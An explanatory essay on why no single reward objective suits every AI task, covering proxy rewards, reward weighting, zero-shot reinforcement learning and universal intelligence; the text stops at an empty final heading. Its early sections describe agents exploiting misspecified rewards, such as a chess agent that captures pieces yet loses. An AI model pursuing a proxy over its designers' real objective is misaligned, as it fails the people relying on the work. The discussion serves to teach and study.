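# Why one objective does not serve every AI task, and how designers weight rewards when resources are limited

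## Objectives, rewards and weights

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from numerical scores. The system tries something and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Engineers have trained chess programs, walking robots and, more recently, language models this way. Designers have to decide what the score measures, and that choice differs greatly between a program that proves theorems and a machine that clears a kitchen table. Whether one objective could serve both, and every other task, depends largely on what "one objective" means, so some terms need defining first.

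### Agents, rewards and returns

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the standard terms. The *agent* learns and makes decisions, and the *environment* is everything it interacts with. A robot's motors and sensors count as part of the environment because the agent cannot change them at will. So does the part of the machine that computes the reward, even when it is inside the robot.

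At each step, the agent receives some information about its surroundings and chooses an action. One step later it gets a *reward*, a single number. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed; formally, it assigns a probability to each action in each situation. Steps need not occur at fixed time intervals. Actions can be movements, but they also include setting the voltage on a motor or writing the next line of a proof.

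Going for the largest immediate reward can ruin what comes later, so training tries to raise the *return*, which is the reward added up over time:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $G_t$ is the return counted from step $t$, $R_{t+1}$ is the next reward, and $\gamma$ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The tenth reward counts for about 39% of its full value when $\gamma$ is 0.9, and about 91% when it is 0.99. When $\gamma$ is 0, only the next reward counts. If the task divides into separate *episodes*, such as games of chess, the designer can set $\gamma$ to 1 and add the rewards undiscounted. If the task never ends, discounting keeps the total finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. Because the same action may turn out differently each time, the agent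 maximises the *expected* return, which is the average over possible outcomes.

### The designer's objective and the training reward

One of the chapter's exercises concerns a robot in a maze. The designer gives the robot a reward of +1 for getting out and nothing otherwise, with no discounting, and then finds that it gets no better at escaping. The designer wanted a quick exit but left speed out of the reward, so an escape after ten steps and an escape after ten thousand both return exactly 1. Either a penalty of 1 for every step inside the maze or a discount rate below 1 would give faster escapes a higher return.

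The maze designer has confused the designer's objective with the training reward. The *designer's objective* is what the people building a system want from it, and the standard by which they judge its behaviour. The *training reward* is the number that training increases. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) writes the first as $r^*$ and the second as $\hat{r}$, an approximation that the agent optimises because the designer's real preferences are too complex to specify exactly. Such a reward is a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for the objective that leaves part of it out. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues describe the two parties as Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, who learns only from the reward she constructs for him.

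Designers write a reward with particular training situations in mind, but the robot later meets others, such as a new kind of terrain. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpreting it in light of those training situations.

Designers can also easily reward the means instead of the end. The textbook's advice for chess is to reward only winning, because an agent that earns points for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them and lose the game. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that rewards often mix means and ends, whether people specify them by hand or a program learns them from people.

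In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) remark that people seldom ask whether the training reward should match the designer's objective. They argue that a *bounded agent* (one with limited perception, memory, time or computation) can do better on that objective when trained with a different reward.

"The system maximises reward" describes the direction in which training pushes, rather than the finished system's goal. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes a person who presses a button to reward an agent each time it puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens whatever computation was going on at the time, which was probably about rubbish and bins, so the agent may never come to aim at getting the button pressed.

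### Weights

Designers nearly always have several aims, but the reward is a single number. Any rule that combines scores on several aims into one number is a *scalarisation*. The simplest is a weighted sum, in which each score is multiplied by a *weight* that sets how much that aim counts relative to the others.

The textbook describes a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. It earns +1 for each object and, to keep the movement smooth, receives a small penalty at each time step according to how jerky the motion is. The weight sets the penalty per unit of jerk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a brisk style of movement places 10 objects a minute with 40 units of jerk, and a gentle style places 8 with 10 units. At a weight of 0.01, the brisk style earns 9.6 and the gentle one 7.9. At 0.1, they earn 6 and 7. They earn the same at about 0.067, where the penalty for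 the 30 extra units of jerk equals the reward for the two extra objects. Training will favour the brisk style below that weight and the gentle style above it, even though the arm and the objects are the same.

Another robot in the chapter collects empty drink cans around an office. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and a penalty of 3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it, so one rescue cancels out three cans. If the penalty were zero, the robot would gain nothing by recharging. Under the chapter's rules, a rescue leaves it with a full battery one step later, just as a trip to the charger does, and it can keep looking for cans in the meantime. The designer might still care a great deal about the colleague who has to fetch the robot, but with a weight of zero that concern would not affect training.

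### Two cases: a theorem prover and a household robot

The first example is a system built to settle open problems in research mathematics. In the simplest case, it succeeds by producing a correct proof or disproof of the stated claim. Everything it has to observe is text: the problem, the published literature, its own earlier attempts and the messages from any checking software. The answer may be extremely hard to find, but not because a camera's view is blocked.

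The problem itself has no deadline, but computation and the money to pay for it are limited. OpenAI put roughly ten thousand cooperating agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and they reached a proof in under four days, according to *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, a Czech news report from e15. The cost can be small, though, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding solutions to its whole set of problems at about $2,000 at the company's commercial rates, excluding the cost of training the model.

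A failed attempt at a proof wastes only the computation that went into it. A wrong proof that people accept does more harm, because mathematicians build new results on old ones. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* notes that an error in one result can undermine the work that follows.

Mathematics has an unusual advantage in checking. A *verifier* is a program or model that judges whether an output is correct, and mathematicians have a very strict one in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small piece of code, the kernel, tests each chain of logic against basic axioms. The kernel has versions in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reported that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI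 company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that ran to roughly 17 million lines of Lean, more than any human could read. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later.

A proof written in ordinary mathematical prose is much harder to check. Referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and still could not certify all of it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems for testing AI systems, is hard to establish without expert review. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the mathematicians behind that test, told Scientific American in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models' errors are unlike those of any human who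 knows the vocabulary.

Lean also certifies only what someone has written in Lean. A Cambridge-led team says the Lean code released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not match the accompanying paper, Hindustan Times reports in *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The team's leader thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. Checking a proof also does not show whether the theorem was worth proving. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, argued in an October 2026 lecture that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, so even a verified proof may fall short of what the designer, or the field, wants.

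A robot that tidies a family's kitchen after dinner succeeds if the people who live there would call the result tidy. For one family, that means the plates are in the dishwasher, the leftovers are in the fridge, and the half-finished jigsaw is still on the table. Another household would want the jigsaw put away, and so might another member of the same household.

The robot has cameras, sensors in its joints and perhaps pressure sensors in its grippers. It cannot see into a closed cupboard or behind the kettle, and its sensors cannot detect whether somebody means to come back for a mug. It also has to act in real time, with only a fraction of a second to catch a slipping glass, and it should finish the whole job before anyone wants the room again. A proof attempt is a natural episode, with a beginning and an end, but a robot with years of service ahead of it has no obvious final step, so discounting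 future rewards suits it.

Mistakes in a kitchen are often permanent. The prover can discard a thousand bad attempts overnight, but nobody will let a robot break a thousand glasses while learning to hold one, and a mistake with a hot pan could injure a small child. A home also has no equivalent of Lean for checking the work. A resident checks it afterwards against a standard she has probably never put into words, and she may not find out for a week that the good knife went through the dishwasher. The textbook suggests giving its can-collecting robot a negative reward "when somebody yells at it", which is roughly the kind of feedback a robot would get in a home.

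### Three meanings of "a single objective"

A *general-purpose objective* is one objective meant to produce good behaviour whatever the task. People can mean at least three different claims by it.

The strongest claim is that one reward with *fixed content* would work for every task. Fixed content means that the same event earns the same points in every task, such as one point whenever the person who set the task says she is satisfied. To refute the claim, an opponent needs only two tasks, one in which that content rewards good work and one in which it rewards bad work. Her satisfaction might be a fairly good measure for cleaning a kitchen, where she can see the worktops, but a bad one for a long proof that she cannot follow. A defender can answer that the point should be given only if she is satisfied after proper checking. But he then has to specify what proper checking involves for proofs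 and for kitchens, and the content has then begun to vary with the task.

A second claim, the reward hypothesis, concerns only the *form* of the objective. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a reward. The reward is a number, and it may measure something different in each task. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this claim about what rewards can express from the "reward is enough" hypothesis, which holds that intelligence and all its abilities serve the maximisation of reward.

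The reward hypothesis already allows different tasks to have different rewards, so the fact that kitchens and theorems need different ones is not evidence against it. A critic has to produce a goal that no reward can capture, and whether that is possible depends largely on what counts as a goal. Abel and colleagues consider goals expressed as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of whole sequences of events. Bowling and colleagues also ask whether the goal belongs to the agent or to a designer observing it from outside. For both the prover and the kitchen robot, the goal belongs to the designer.

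The third claim is about an *average*. Each system gets a score on every task, and the one with the highest average is called the best. Each task can keep its own reward, and the single objective is to maximize the average. Suppose one system scores 0.9 on proofs and 0.3 on cleaning kitchens, and another scores 0.6 and 0.7. If the two tasks count equally, the second system wins by 0.65 to 0.60. If proofs carry four fifths of the weight, the first wins by 0.78 to 0.62. The objection to an average is that somebody must first decide which tasks to include and how much each one counts, and must also score a proof and a clean worktop on the same scale.

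An argument that refutes one of these claims may not refute the other two, so each needs its own test, starting with fixed content.

### One objective and one model

A single *model*, meaning the trained network itself, can be trained with several rewards. A developer can reward the same network in mathematics when the Lean proof checker accepts its proof, in conversation when people rate its answer highly, and in robot control when the plates reach the dishwasher. The same reward can also be used to train separate models. For example, plus one for a win and minus one for a loss could train any number of chess programs, each of them a *narrow system*, which its makers build and judge for one task or one family of tasks.

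A developer who uses separate rewards for mathematics, conversation and housework does in a sense optimize a single number, because training pushes up the average of the three rewards, weighted by each task's share of the training mix. But the fact that one general-purpose model can both prove theorems and steer a robot is not, by itself, evidence that its training rewarded the same thing in both tasks. To establish that, we would need to know what its developers rewarded in each.

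## Rewards meant to suit any task

### Two tasks and one lamp

One reward with fixed content cannot serve every task. Suppose a household robot finishes its evening in a living room with the lamp on. On some nights the owner wants the lamp left on for a guest who will be home late, and on others she wants it off. The room looks the same to the robot on both kinds of night. The training reward depends only on what happens in the room, so the robot also receives the same reward on both.

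The policies that do best at "leave the lamp on" form a set $\Pi_{\text{on}}$, and those that do best at "switch it off" form a set $\Pi_{\text{off}}$. No policy belongs to both sets, because the lamp cannot end the night both on and off. Training on the shared reward gives the robot one policy, which must lie outside at least one of the sets, so the robot falls short on at least one of the tasks. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because the robot would then do the wrong thing on half the nights for each task. A bigger network or longer training wouldn't help either, because the argument doesn't depend on how capable the robot is.

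The same reasoning works for any two tasks in one environment that share no optimal policy. It does not apply to compatible tasks (the robot can leave the lamp on and also recharge its battery), and it does not show how far short of optimal a single policy must fall. If two tasks conflict only slightly, a compromise policy might be nearly optimal for both, though the lamp example allows no such compromise.

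Adding the two tasks' rewards fails as well. If one gives +1 for a lit lamp and −1 for a dark one, and the other gives the reverse, the total is always zero. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of conflict on a small network that outputs whole numbers. One reward favoured numbers with the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and the other favoured the opposite parity. Under ordinary training the rewards cancelled and the network learned nothing. The researchers then changed the objective so that the network gave several answers at once and only the best answer under each reward counted. The network then learned to divide its answers between the two parities, and a single answer was right about half the time. A theorem prover could use such a policy because it can submit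 ten attempts to Lean and keep the one that passes, but the robot has to leave the lamp in one state.

### Making the task an input

The strongest reply is that somebody should tell the robot which task it has. Let $g$ stand for the goal, and give the policy both the state of the room $s$ and the goal. The reward becomes

$$r(s, g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ satisfies } g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

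The formula is the same for every task, and the lamp example is no longer a counterexample to it, because the robot now receives a different input on each of the two kinds of night. A single policy can therefore behave differently on each.

In *goal-conditioned* reinforcement learning, designers train a policy to reach any goal state from any other. But many tasks cannot be described as reaching a state. A robot told to "keep the noise down while the baby sleeps" has to do its other tasks quietly, and no snapshot of the kitchen would show whether it had complied. The thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that goal-conditioned methods do not reliably extend to rewards that no goal state can express.

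A reward based on instructions in ordinary language applies to more tasks. "One point when the instruction has been carried out" seems to apply equally to the lamp, the kitchen and an open problem in mathematics. This is formally a single reward, but any list of rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, one for each task, can be turned into a single reward by defining $R(s, i) = r_i(s)$. On task $i$, $R$ gives exactly what that task's own reward would have given. The construction works even if the rewards in the list contradict each other, so the existence of $R$ doesn't show that the tasks have anything in common, and someone still has to write the reward for each task.

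When the reward depends on following instructions, the list's role is played by a judge, which is the person, program or model that decides whether an outcome satisfies an instruction. Even if the reward were "do what Alice says", Alice, the designer in the thought experiment by Abel and colleagues, would still have to choose the task and translate it into a signal. She can use Lean to check a proof for "prove this statement", but "tidy the kitchen" needs a judge that can decide what the instruction leaves open, such as whether a half-finished jigsaw should be put away.

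GX-Chen and colleagues point out that prompts to language models often under-specify what the user prefers. They also tested unreliable judges. Each mathematics problem had a panel of eight judges, and a judge gave a reward of 1 when the answer matched that judge's own target. Depending on the run, six, three or only one of the eight had the right target, and the learner did not know which. Training on sets of answers withstood the bad judges better than standard training did. However, every run still had at least one correct judge, which the instruction alone could not have supplied.

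The reply keeps a single formula for the reward, but what the formula rewards is no longer fixed. The designer has to get the judging right for every instruction the system might receive.

### Objectives that name no task

A different approach leaves the task out of training altogether and rewards something that might be useful whatever the task turns out to be.

An agent receives a *curiosity* reward for reaching unfamiliar states, or for observations that its own model of the world predicted badly. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. Some curiosity rewards shrink over the course of training, so a long-trained agent has little incentive to explore somewhere new. This paper's reward resets with each new task and fades over the agent's first few attempts at it.

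*Empowerment* rewards an agent for keeping many future states within reach. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's next few actions and the resulting state, where *mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the results of actions are fully predictable, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in that many steps. A robot that can reach eight states has an empowerment of 3 bits ($\log_2 8$). If it gets stuck behind a sofa and can reach only two, its empowerment falls to 1 bit.

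Neither objective determines whether the robot should leave the lamp on or off. A curiosity reward might lead the robot to flick the switch a few times and move on, leaving the lamp in either state. Empowerment is the same with the lamp on or off, provided the switch works both ways. Empowerment discourages breaking a glass because the damage can't be undone, but it also discourages cooking the last egg for the same reason. A novelty bonus could also fail in mathematics, by endlessly rewarding a prover for trivial results such as $2+3=5$ and then $2+4=6$.

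*Skill discovery* trains a collection of behaviours. The policy receives a code $z$ along with its observations, and training favours behaviour from which an onlooker could work out the code. One code might come to mean walking to the window and another circling the table. The objective is the mutual information between the code and the states that the agent visits:

$$I(s; z) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho(s \mid z) \,\|\, \rho(s)\big) \right].$$

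Here $\rho(s \mid z)$ is the share of time that skill $z$ spends in state $s$ (with later time discounted), $\rho(s)$ is the average share over the skills, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The objective is high when each skill divides its time among states very differently from the average.

In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) used a geometric argument to show which later tasks such skills will be good for. They described each policy by the share of its time it spends in each state. With three states, the three shares add up to 1, so each policy is a point in a triangle. The points that some policy can achieve form a flat-sided shape called a polytope. If the reward depends only on the state, the return is proportional to $\sum_s \rho(s)\,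 r(s)$, where $\rho(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$ and $r(s)$ is the reward there. Because this sum is linear in the shares, at least one corner of the polytope always achieves the highest return, and each corner is best for some reward.

Training by mutual information finds only skills at corners, so each skill is optimal for some reward, but it reaches very few of the corners. Barring a coincidence in the geometry, it finds at most $|S|$ distinct skills, where $|S|$ is the number of states, while there can be as many as $|A|^{|S|}$ corners, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, that means at most 10 skills and up to 1,048,576 corners. Adding more codes only duplicates existing skills. If the only best policy for a household's reward is at a missing corner, even the best learned skill will perform worse on that reward than a policy trained on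 it directly.

The paper's main theorem is more favourable. It treats the skills as a place to start learning, and supposes that an adversary picks the reward after the skills are in place. The agent begins from a distribution over states $\rho$ and moves to a new one, $\rho^*$. Its cost has two parts: its *regret*, meaning how far its return falls short of the best possible, and the distance it had to move. Then

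$$\min_{\rho} \max_{r} \min_{\rho^*} \left[ \text{regret}(\rho^*, r) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho) \right] = \max_{p(z)} I(s; z),$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability that training gives to each skill. The best starting distribution is the average over the learned skills. It is much like choosing a site for a fire station so as to shorten the drive to the furthest house. Pushing the skills apart moves their average towards whichever policy is hardest to reach.

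The result is about the worst case. A designer who has some idea what the household will ask for could probably choose a better starting point for those requests. Eysenbach and colleagues call their model of adaptation idealised. It lets the agent move directly from one distribution over states to another, and leaves out how the agent would collect the data or change the network's parameters. The agent also cannot adapt until it has a reward for the actual task, so even in this theorem the task-free objective supplies only the starting point.

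### Successor features

*Successor features* allow a designer to put off choosing the weights until after training. The designer picks some features of what happens, written as a list of numbers $\phi$, and assumes that the reward for any later task will be a weighted sum of them, $r = w \cdot \phi$. For each policy $\pi$, the system learns the discounted total of each feature that the policy can expect to accumulate:

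$$\psi^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[ \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi_t \right], \qquad \text{return of } \pi = w \cdot \psi^{\pi}.$$

The totals do not depend on the weights, so the system can calculate every stored policy's return on a new task without further training. It multiplies each of a policy's totals by the new task's corresponding weight and adds the results.

Suppose the first feature counts plates put away and the second counts square metres of floor swept. One stored policy mostly puts away plates and has totals of (8, 1). Another mostly sweeps and has totals of (3, 6). If the household cares only about plates, the weights are (1, 0), so the plates policy is worth 8 and the sweeping policy 3. With weights of (0.3, 0.7), the plates policy is worth $0.3 \times 8 + 0.7 \times 1 = 3.1$ and the sweeping policy $0.3 \times 3 + 0.7 \times 6 = 5.1$, so the robot should use the sweeping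 policy. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), both are worth 4.5.

The robot can switch between stored policies during the evening. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) combines the stored totals with a rule called *generalised policy improvement*. In each situation, the robot calculates what every stored policy would go on to earn after each possible action, then takes the action with the highest figure. If the figures are exact, the combined policy earns at least as much as the best single stored policy, as *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) sets out. It may still earn less than the optimal policy. For example, a policy that nobody trained might earn (6, 5), which is worth 5.5 at equal weights, but the rule is not guaranteed to find it.

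The choice of features is a more serious limit. If no feature records whether the good knife went through the dishwasher, no choice of weights will make the robot keep it out. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees still hold when the new reward is not a weighted sum of the features. But these guarantees cover overall return, so the robot could still put the knife in the dishwasher.

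### Zero-shot reinforcement learning

Recent work has tried to learn the features as well. In *zero-shot* reinforcement learning, an agent first practises in an environment with no task reward and must then handle any task there without further training or planning. Researchers call the resulting systems *behavioural foundation models*. A common design, the forward-backward method, starts from the *successor measure*, which records how much discounted time a policy will go on to spend in each state. Multiplying those times by any reward and adding up gives the policy's return. A full record for every policy would be far too large, so the method approximates it with two networks:

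$$M^{\pi_z}(s' \mid s, a) \approx F(s, a, z)^{\top} B(s')\, \rho(s').$$

$B$ turns each state into a short list of numbers, $F$ predicts how those numbers will accumulate after action $a$ in state $s$, $\rho$ is how common each state is in the training data, and $z$ is a code that selects a policy. To set a task, the designer labels a sample of stored states with their rewards and computes $z$ as the average of $r(s)B(s)$. For the lamp, the designer labels lit rooms 1 and dark rooms 0, and reverses the labels on the other nights. The designer still has to supply the reward that the two-task argument requires, but can do so after training.

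In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues built such a model, Meta Motivo, to control a simulated human body. They tested it on 45 rewards for behaviors such as jumping or moving forward, 50 target poses and a large set of motions to imitate. On the rewards, it reached 61% of the score of a standard algorithm retrained from scratch for each one. Across all three kinds of task, it reached 73.4% of the best specialist's performance. A larger version with 288 million parameters raised the figure for rewards to 72%. Working out the policy for a new reward and running it took about 12 seconds. A planner with access to the simulator scored about 18% higher but needed at least half an hour per episode.

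Meta Motivo compared better with the retrained specialists in human ratings than in reward scores. Fifty people compared clips of the two and found that they succeeded at the reward tasks about equally often. The raters judged Meta Motivo's movement more human-like in 83% of cases and the specialist's in 4%. The rewards did not measure how human-like the movement was, but training had pushed Meta Motivo to resemble about 29 hours of recorded human motion. The designers had therefore still chosen what good movement looks like, even though they trained the model without a task reward.

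The choice is more explicit in work on a physical robot. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, trained one policy in simulation and ran it on a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 powered joints. Without retraining, they could have it imitate a dance, take up a pose or follow a reward for walking speed or wrist height. Adding two rewards made it walk backwards with its arms raised. But the policy's training objective also contained penalties for unsafe movements, such as driving a joint to its limit, and a term for human-likeness, each with its own weight. The real-world tests were mostly demonstrations. In simulation, the version that could run on the real robot scored about 26% lower on reward tasks than an idealised version with full information about its own body, and about 2% lower on imitation. The researchers attribute the larger gap partly to sparse rewards, which are given in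 so few states that small errors can miss them.

Meta Motivo is still far from being able to clear a kitchen. It senses only its own body, cannot handle objects or find its way around, and does badly at movements on the ground, which are rare in its motion data.

*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested zero-shot methods on nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, with five ways of learning the features. The usual way of turning a reward into a code, a least-squares fit, succeeded 28.7% of the time on average, and the paper's improved method succeeded 35.1% of the time. The improved method's success rate was 44.7% for moving one cube but 7.3% for two cubes, where four of the five feature sets stayed below 4%. On one shared set of features, the improved method averaged 39.1% and goal-conditioned training averaged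 37.7%, though goal-conditioned training was better at the two-cube task.

In theory, the zero-shot policy is optimal whenever the reward is a weighted sum of the learned features. Real rewards often aren't, and a least-squares fit can then have a small total error while misjudging the few states that matter, if nearly every other state has zero reward. Tu and colleagues' method therefore pushes the estimated rewards of good and bad states apart. Adding features does not solve the problem. In one maze, with the same number of labelled states, the least-squares method succeeded 74.3% of the time with 50 features and 9.2% with 500.

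Changes in the environment also cause problems for these models. Grigsby and colleagues found that standard zero-shot models handled new rewards in one fixed grid world but performed very poorly when trained across several with different layouts. The model could not distinguish between the worlds, so it learned an average policy that suited none of them. The effect was milder in a simulated humanoid. Training under varying wind and gravity raised its average joint-position error from 117.2 to 132.7, and adding a component that inferred the current conditions reduced the error to 121.5. A household robot would need something similar because kitchens are laid out differently. Their full system also trains on any task rewards the designers already have.

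The labelled states may be the hardest thing to supply in a home. A programmer can easily label stored images by whether a lamp is on, but nobody has a set of kitchen images labelled by whether a particular family would be content with them. Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, points out that when the reward is a user's direct feedback, the agent can discover it only by acting and seeing what happens. Bagot proposes exploring with behaviours the model already has, favouring those whose reward is still uncertain, which in a home would mean testing them on the family.

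## Averaging over all tasks and the no-free-lunch theorem

### Universal intelligence

The remaining candidate for a single objective, the average score over all tasks, depends on which tasks count and by how much. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who later became senior researchers at Google DeepMind, tried to settle both questions mathematically. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed psychologists' definitions of intelligence, reduced them to an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote that as a formula:

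$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the policy $\pi$, and $\mu$ is one environment. An environment includes its reward, so a kitchen with a reward for a lit lamp and the same kitchen with a reward for an unlit lamp are two environments. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the policy's expected total reward in $\mu$. The cap of 1 puts proofs and clean worktops on the same scale, but that scale is arbitrary because nobody has compared what they are worth.

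$K(\mu)$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long run of coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

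The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to environments with short descriptions because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The formula is meant to reward agents that would guess 10.

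A narrow system scores badly on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, would score high in one environment with a small weight and very low everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude agent that keeps a table of which action has produced the most reward after each observation. AIXI gets the highest possible score. It is a theoretical agent that considers every environment in $E$, weights each one as the formula does, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

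No computer can run AIXI or calculate $K$ exactly, so nobody can train a system on $\Upsilon$ itself. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it by generating random programs, testing the agent in the environments those programs describe, and weighting the results. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

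The weights would also be a strange choice for anyone buying a household robot. Describing a real kitchen takes a very long program, so excellent work in that kitchen would add almost nothing to the robot's score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to performance across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weighting.

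### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter fix a *reference machine*, a universal computer on which all the programs run. Switching machines changes $K$ by at most a constant, because a fixed program can translate one language into the other. But a constant of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change which of two agents scores higher, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents as long as the machines were simple.

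Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be arbitrarily large. Suppose AIXI, using the ordinary weights, starts with a particular action. In some environment, that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. Suppose this environment now gets 99% of the total weight, and the remaining 1% is divided among all the environments in their old proportions, so each still has some weight. The same AIXI agent then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

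The same freedom to choose weights can give a poor agent a high score. For any policy that a computer can run, some choice of weights puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. Leike and Hutter give the example of the policy "do nothing". Under weights chosen to favor that policy, a robot that never moves would be rated almost as intelligent as an agent can be.

An obvious objection is that these weights are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind them are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One proposal is to require that a machine and the original it is compared with can each imitate the other with a short program, but this may not exclude many machines. One of Leike and Hutter's machines makes AIXI stick to a fixed policy for as long as it expects that policy to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward, yet it needs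 at most seven extra bits to run any program written for the original. The proposal also requires somebody to choose the original machine.

Comparing policies without weighting the environments doesn't help either. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* over a set of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto-optimal over the set of all computable environments. If two policies act differently in some situation, then some environment gives the maximum reward from then on for one policy's choice and nothing for the other's, and another environment does the reverse. Neither policy therefore does at least as well as the other in every environment, so any ranking of the two depends on the weights.

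### Counting the possible worlds

When the number of tasks is finite, a designer can weight them all equally. The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which the computer scientist David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, partly with William Macready, show that every method of learning or search does equally well when all possible problems are weighted equally. That average therefore gives no reason to prefer one method over another.

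A case with three kitchen drawers is small enough to prove by counting. Each drawer is either full or empty, so there are $2^3 = 8$ possible arrangements. A robot opens the first two drawers and predicts whether the third is full. Whatever it sees, exactly two arrangements fit, one with the third drawer full and one with it empty, so any prediction rule is right in one and wrong in the other. The first two drawers can be full or empty in four ways, so the rule is right in four of the eight arrangements.

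That is true of "the same as the last drawer", "the opposite of the last drawer" and each of the other 14 possible rules, and also of a robot with an enormous neural network. The robot does no better at searching than at predicting. If it is looking for a full drawer, whichever unopened drawer it tries next is full in half of the remaining arrangements.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a larger example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. A learner has seen that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict its output for 0. Sixteen inputs remain unseen, each with 19 possible outputs, so $19^{16}$ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the observations. Exactly $19^{15}$ of them (about 15 quintillion) map 0 to 0, and the same number map it to each of the other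 18 numbers.

Most people would guess that the function returns whatever it is given, so that 0 becomes 0. But the function

$$f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

also fits, because the product is zero at 4, 8 and 11. (The notation "mod 19" means that only the remainder after dividing by 19 counts.) It turns 0 into 9. The three observations alone give no reason to prefer one function to the other.

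Ebtekar and colleagues show that the success of simple guesses on earlier problems does not make them more likely to work on the next one, because the same counting applies to sequences of problems. Even if a learner has completely solved a hundred problems, every possible solution to the next one fits equally many of the possible sequences. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. An infinite population contains equal numbers of creatures wired to compute each possible function, and each day only those that give the right answer survive. After three days, all the survivors have answered 4, 8 and 11 correctly. On the fourth day, a new input kills 18 out of every 19 of them, the same proportion as if they had guessed at random. Selection improves the odds only if the original population contained more creatures computing some functions than others.

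### What the theorem covers

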